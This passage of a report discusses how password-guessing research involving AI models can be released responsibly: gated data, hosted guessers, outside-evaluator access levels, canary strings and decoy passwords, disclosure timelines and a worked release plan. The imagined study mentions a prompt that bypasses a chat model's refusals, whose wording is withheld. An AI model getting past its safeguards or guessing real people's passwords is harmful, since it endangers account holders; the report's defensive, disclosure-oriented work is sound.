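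| Analysis on the holder's own machines | The holder, who reviews each program and each result | Every run, every file opened and every result released | Results reveal individuals, or the holder turns critics away |

*A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation* (2026) presents 1,554 prompts for testing whether models refuse to write harmful programs. The researchers plan to publish their code openly and share the prompt text on request with bona fide researchers in defensive fields. Before opening access, they give the maintainers of the four source collections 14 days to review the release. They also provide a takedown procedure, which can stop further downloads but can't remove copies that people already have.

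*RiskHarvester* (2025) makes a similar division between its public tool, which helps companies decide which passwords and keys to remove from their software first, and its restricted dataset. Researchers and tool developers can get the dataset only under a data protection agreement, because it contains sensitive information. Participants in the study's survey were also asked not to test whether the credentials worked. Such agreements and requests discourage careless use and make it easier to hold someone responsible, but they don't prevent a dishonest participant from trying the credentials.

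A team can also keep a trained guesser on its own server and let approved people use it there. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) proposes such a system for AI models in general. The provider sorts sensitive outputs into categories and decides what proof of identity or qualification each requires. When the model starts to produce a sensitive answer, the system checks whether the user has the right credentials. It can then give the answer, refuse or record the exchange for review.

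Wybitul estimates that an identity check would cost less than $2 per user. The check would mainly deter misuse and leave a record for later investigation. For the most sensitive categories, he suggests using existing professional certificates, such as those for handling dangerous pathogens. Password research has no obvious equivalent, so a team would have to rely on the applicant's institution and a written description of the project.

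With a hosted guesser, anyone could submit a password and receive a broad rating of its strength. Approved researchers could submit test sets and receive aggregate curves. Only a few people, if any, could request guesses of a named person's password. The main dangers are stolen accounts and approved users who lie about their purpose. The logs are also sensitive, because they link real identities to requests and could contain submitted passwords. Wybitul acknowledges the risk of surveillance and warns that researchers in some countries may not be able to get the required certificates. His proposal is theoretical, and he has not tested how well it would stop attackers.

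At the strictest level, researchers send a program to the data holder and get back only the results, as in the Carnegie Mellon study. But comparing results from repeated requests can reveal information about a single account. Suppose a researcher asks how many of 1,000 accounts a list of guesses opens, and the answer is 412. If the researcher repeats the test without Marta Lind's account and gets 411, the list must contain Marta's password. The holder can prevent this by fixing the test set in advance, refusing nearly identical requests or adding random noise to the totals.

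### Access for outside evaluators

Companies face similar choices when outsiders test a model before its release. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, companies should give "appropriate" access, but the code does not define the term. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, propose three levels of access. The last column of the table applies them to password guessing.

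| Level | Access to the model | Information about the company's own tests | Use in a password test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Questions and answers, possibly with safeguards off | Short statements, such as whether internal results conflict with the evaluator's | Collecting the model's actual guesses |
| 2 | Also the model's scores for each possible next piece of text, and the ability to train it further | Methods, sample sizes and confidence intervals | Estimating guess numbers too large to reach by collecting guesses |
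| 3 | Full access to the model's internal workings | Full reports, transcripts and tests of safeguards | Checking the company's conclusions in detail |

The second level matters a lot for password guessing because it lets evaluators get the model's scores for passwords they choose, so they can use the Monte Carlo method. It also creates a risk for the company, because outsiders can use such scores to work out details of the model's design. Further training creates a risk for the evaluator, who would have to upload passwords to the company's servers. Only passwords created for research are suitable for this.

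Evaluators also need time. Under the code of practice, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most tests, but Charnock and colleagues report that two outside groups had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. An evaluator with so little time can run an existing test but probably can't recruit participants or correct a faulty setup.

Charnock and colleagues suggest protecting sensitive material with accounts that expire automatically, access only to what each person needs, and logs of the files each person opens. Companies can also redact hazardous details that are not essential to the results, or require confidentiality agreements. In a password report, they could remove recovered passwords and the wording of successful prompts but leave the number of attempts and successes. The report should mark and explain every removal, and someone outside the company should confirm that the full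 version supports the same conclusion. A confidentiality agreement that covers the conclusion would defeat the purpose of an outside test.

### Keeping a test uncontaminated

A test loses value once its answers enter a model's training data. If the test file includes a canary string, developers can search their training data for the string and remove any file that contains it. Evaluators can also ask a finished model to complete the string, which it could not guess by chance. A correct completion is strong evidence that the string was in the model's training data, most likely as part of the test file.

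A canary string works only if developers look for it and everyone who copies the file keeps it. A model's failure to complete the string is weak evidence that it wasn't trained on the file, because a model can learn from a file without memorising that particular line. Canaries also can't protect old leaks such as RockYou, because thousands of copies without one already exist.

Researchers usually split password lists into single lines and discard long entries, so a typical canary would never reach a model limited to ten-character passwords. Evaluators can instead scatter invented random passwords of normal length through the list. There are about 5 × 10^19 possible ten-character strings, so a billion random guesses would have about a one in 50 billion chance of including a particular one. A guesser that produces one of these decoys has therefore almost certainly learned from the list. Giving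 each approved researcher a copy with different decoys can also help trace a leak. The evaluators must leave the decoys out of the score.

A private test set offers better protection while it stays private. *BulkPR-Bench* (2026), a test of how AI agents handle proposed changes to software, keeps its answers and checking programs secret until the formal evaluation. The order of the changes depends on a public source of random numbers, so the organisers can't choose one that favours a particular system. They plan to publish the material afterwards in a labelled version tied to the reported results. Others can then check the original scores, and later evaluators will know that newer models may have seen the answers.

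A private test set should have at least one independent reviewer, because outsiders can't find mistakes in a test they can't see. After Li and colleagues filtered out faulty KaliBench examples, a later review found that 4.9% of the remaining ones were invalid. Even when a test is private, developers who submit many versions of a guesser and keep the best will gradually adapt it to the test. Limiting the number of submissions reduces this problem.

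Evaluators can replace passwords already used in a test with new ones from the same population, but the new set may be easier or harder to guess. At a match rate of about 22.5%, the results for two random sets of 1,000 passwords would differ by chance by up to 3.7 percentage points about 95% of the time. Running the same conventional guesser on both sets shows whether their difficulty differs. Evaluators should not automatically publish the retired passwords, because their owners may still use them.

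### Reporting a worrying result

Researchers should first tell whoever can reduce the danger. If a test reveals a password that still opens a real account, the service needs to know immediately so it can lock the account or force a reset. If a company's hosted model gives an attacker substantial help, its developer can add safeguards or delay a release. If people have already downloaded the model, the researchers should concentrate on warning services and the makers of blocklists and strength meters. A government body such as the UK's AI Security Institute may be able to warn many services without publishing the details.

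The researchers should agree on a publication date with the developer before the test begins. Otherwise the developer could keep asking for more time and bury an unwelcome result. A short extension makes sense if the developer is close to finishing a safeguard. Better password guessing is harder to fix than a software flaw because people will keep using weak passwords for years, so waiting until the danger has disappeared would often mean never publishing.

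Companies usually report such tests in a system card, a document that describes a model's abilities and risks. Readers can't evaluate a claim such as "the model raised novices' success by ten percentage points" without the group sizes. If success rose from 20% to 30% with 30 people in each group, the 95% margin of error is about 22 points, so the model may have had no effect. With 300 people in each group, the margin is about seven points, and the result is good evidence that the model helped.

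Publishing those group sizes gives an attacker nothing useful, and neither do most of the other details readers need to check a system card: the model version, whether safeguards were on, the participants' experience, the tools available to the control group, the guessing budget, the number of refusals and the limit the company set in advance. Most of this corresponds to the second level of information in the scheme by Charnock and colleagues. The company can reserve transcripts and successful prompts for approved evaluators. If it reports only that the model "showed no meaningful uplift", readers cannot check the claim.

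### A release decision for an imagined study

Suppose a university team adapts a free language model to guess passwords from personal details. With an ethics board's approval, the team trains the model on 60,000 stolen records that link names and birthdays to passwords. It then tests the model on 2,000 volunteers. The model finds 24% of their passwords within 100 guesses, compared with 18% for the best conventional method. The team also tests a commercial chat model on invented people and finds a prompt that gets past its refusals.

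| Item | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing curves | Public, with sample sizes and margins of error | They support the main result and identify nobody. |
| Description of the method | Public, including the baselines and the type of training data | Readers can judge the comparison and defenders can prepare. |
| Scoring code | Public | It helps to find errors and does not generate guesses. |
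| Training and generation code | Gated | Reviewers need it, but it would save attackers a lot of work. |
| Volunteers' passwords | Analysis on the team's machines for two years, then deletion | The volunteers agreed to research, and some may have reused a password. |
| Stolen records | Deleted after the results have been checked | Another copy would endanger people who never agreed to take part. |
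| Trained guesser | No copies released; approved defenders can test it on the team's machines for two years, then deletion | It may produce a real person's password from their details. |
| Guess lists | Deleted after a second person has recounted the matches | Each list concerns one person and may contain that person's password. |
| Prompts | Ordinary ones public; the successful bypass goes to the developer first and later to approved evaluators | The developer can respond before more people learn of it. |
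| Transcripts | A redacted random sample public; the rest available to approved evaluators | Random selection prevents the team from showing only favourable cases. |

The hardest decision is whether to release the trained guesser. The method gain of six percentage points is substantial, and independent researchers would learn more from having their own copy than from using it on the team's server. But the guesser learned from linked records that most attackers don't have, and the team can't rule out that it memorised some of them. Before approving a defender's test, the team checks that the defender is allowed to use the personal details involved. The team returns only totals, because a list of successful guesses would reveal passwords.

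Someone with similar records could use the code to build another guesser. As a compromise, the team asks applicants to state their purpose in writing and gives the code only to those whose institutions confirm their identity. The team accepts that a copy may eventually leak, but anyone who obtained it would still lack the training records and the finished guesser.

On the day the team confirms the bypass, it tells the chat model's developer and sets a publication date 60 days later. It also sends the aggregate results to organisations that maintain password strength meters. The team publishes the paper on that date whether or not the developer has finished its safeguard, but leaves out the wording of the bypass.

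The team would decide differently about the guesser if they had trained it only on RockYou and it had improved on existing free tools by half a percentage point. Attackers would gain little from such a model, and releasing it would let anyone check the result. The team would first test whether the model reproduces rare RockYou passwords that contain names or telephone numbers, and publish it if they found no serious problem.
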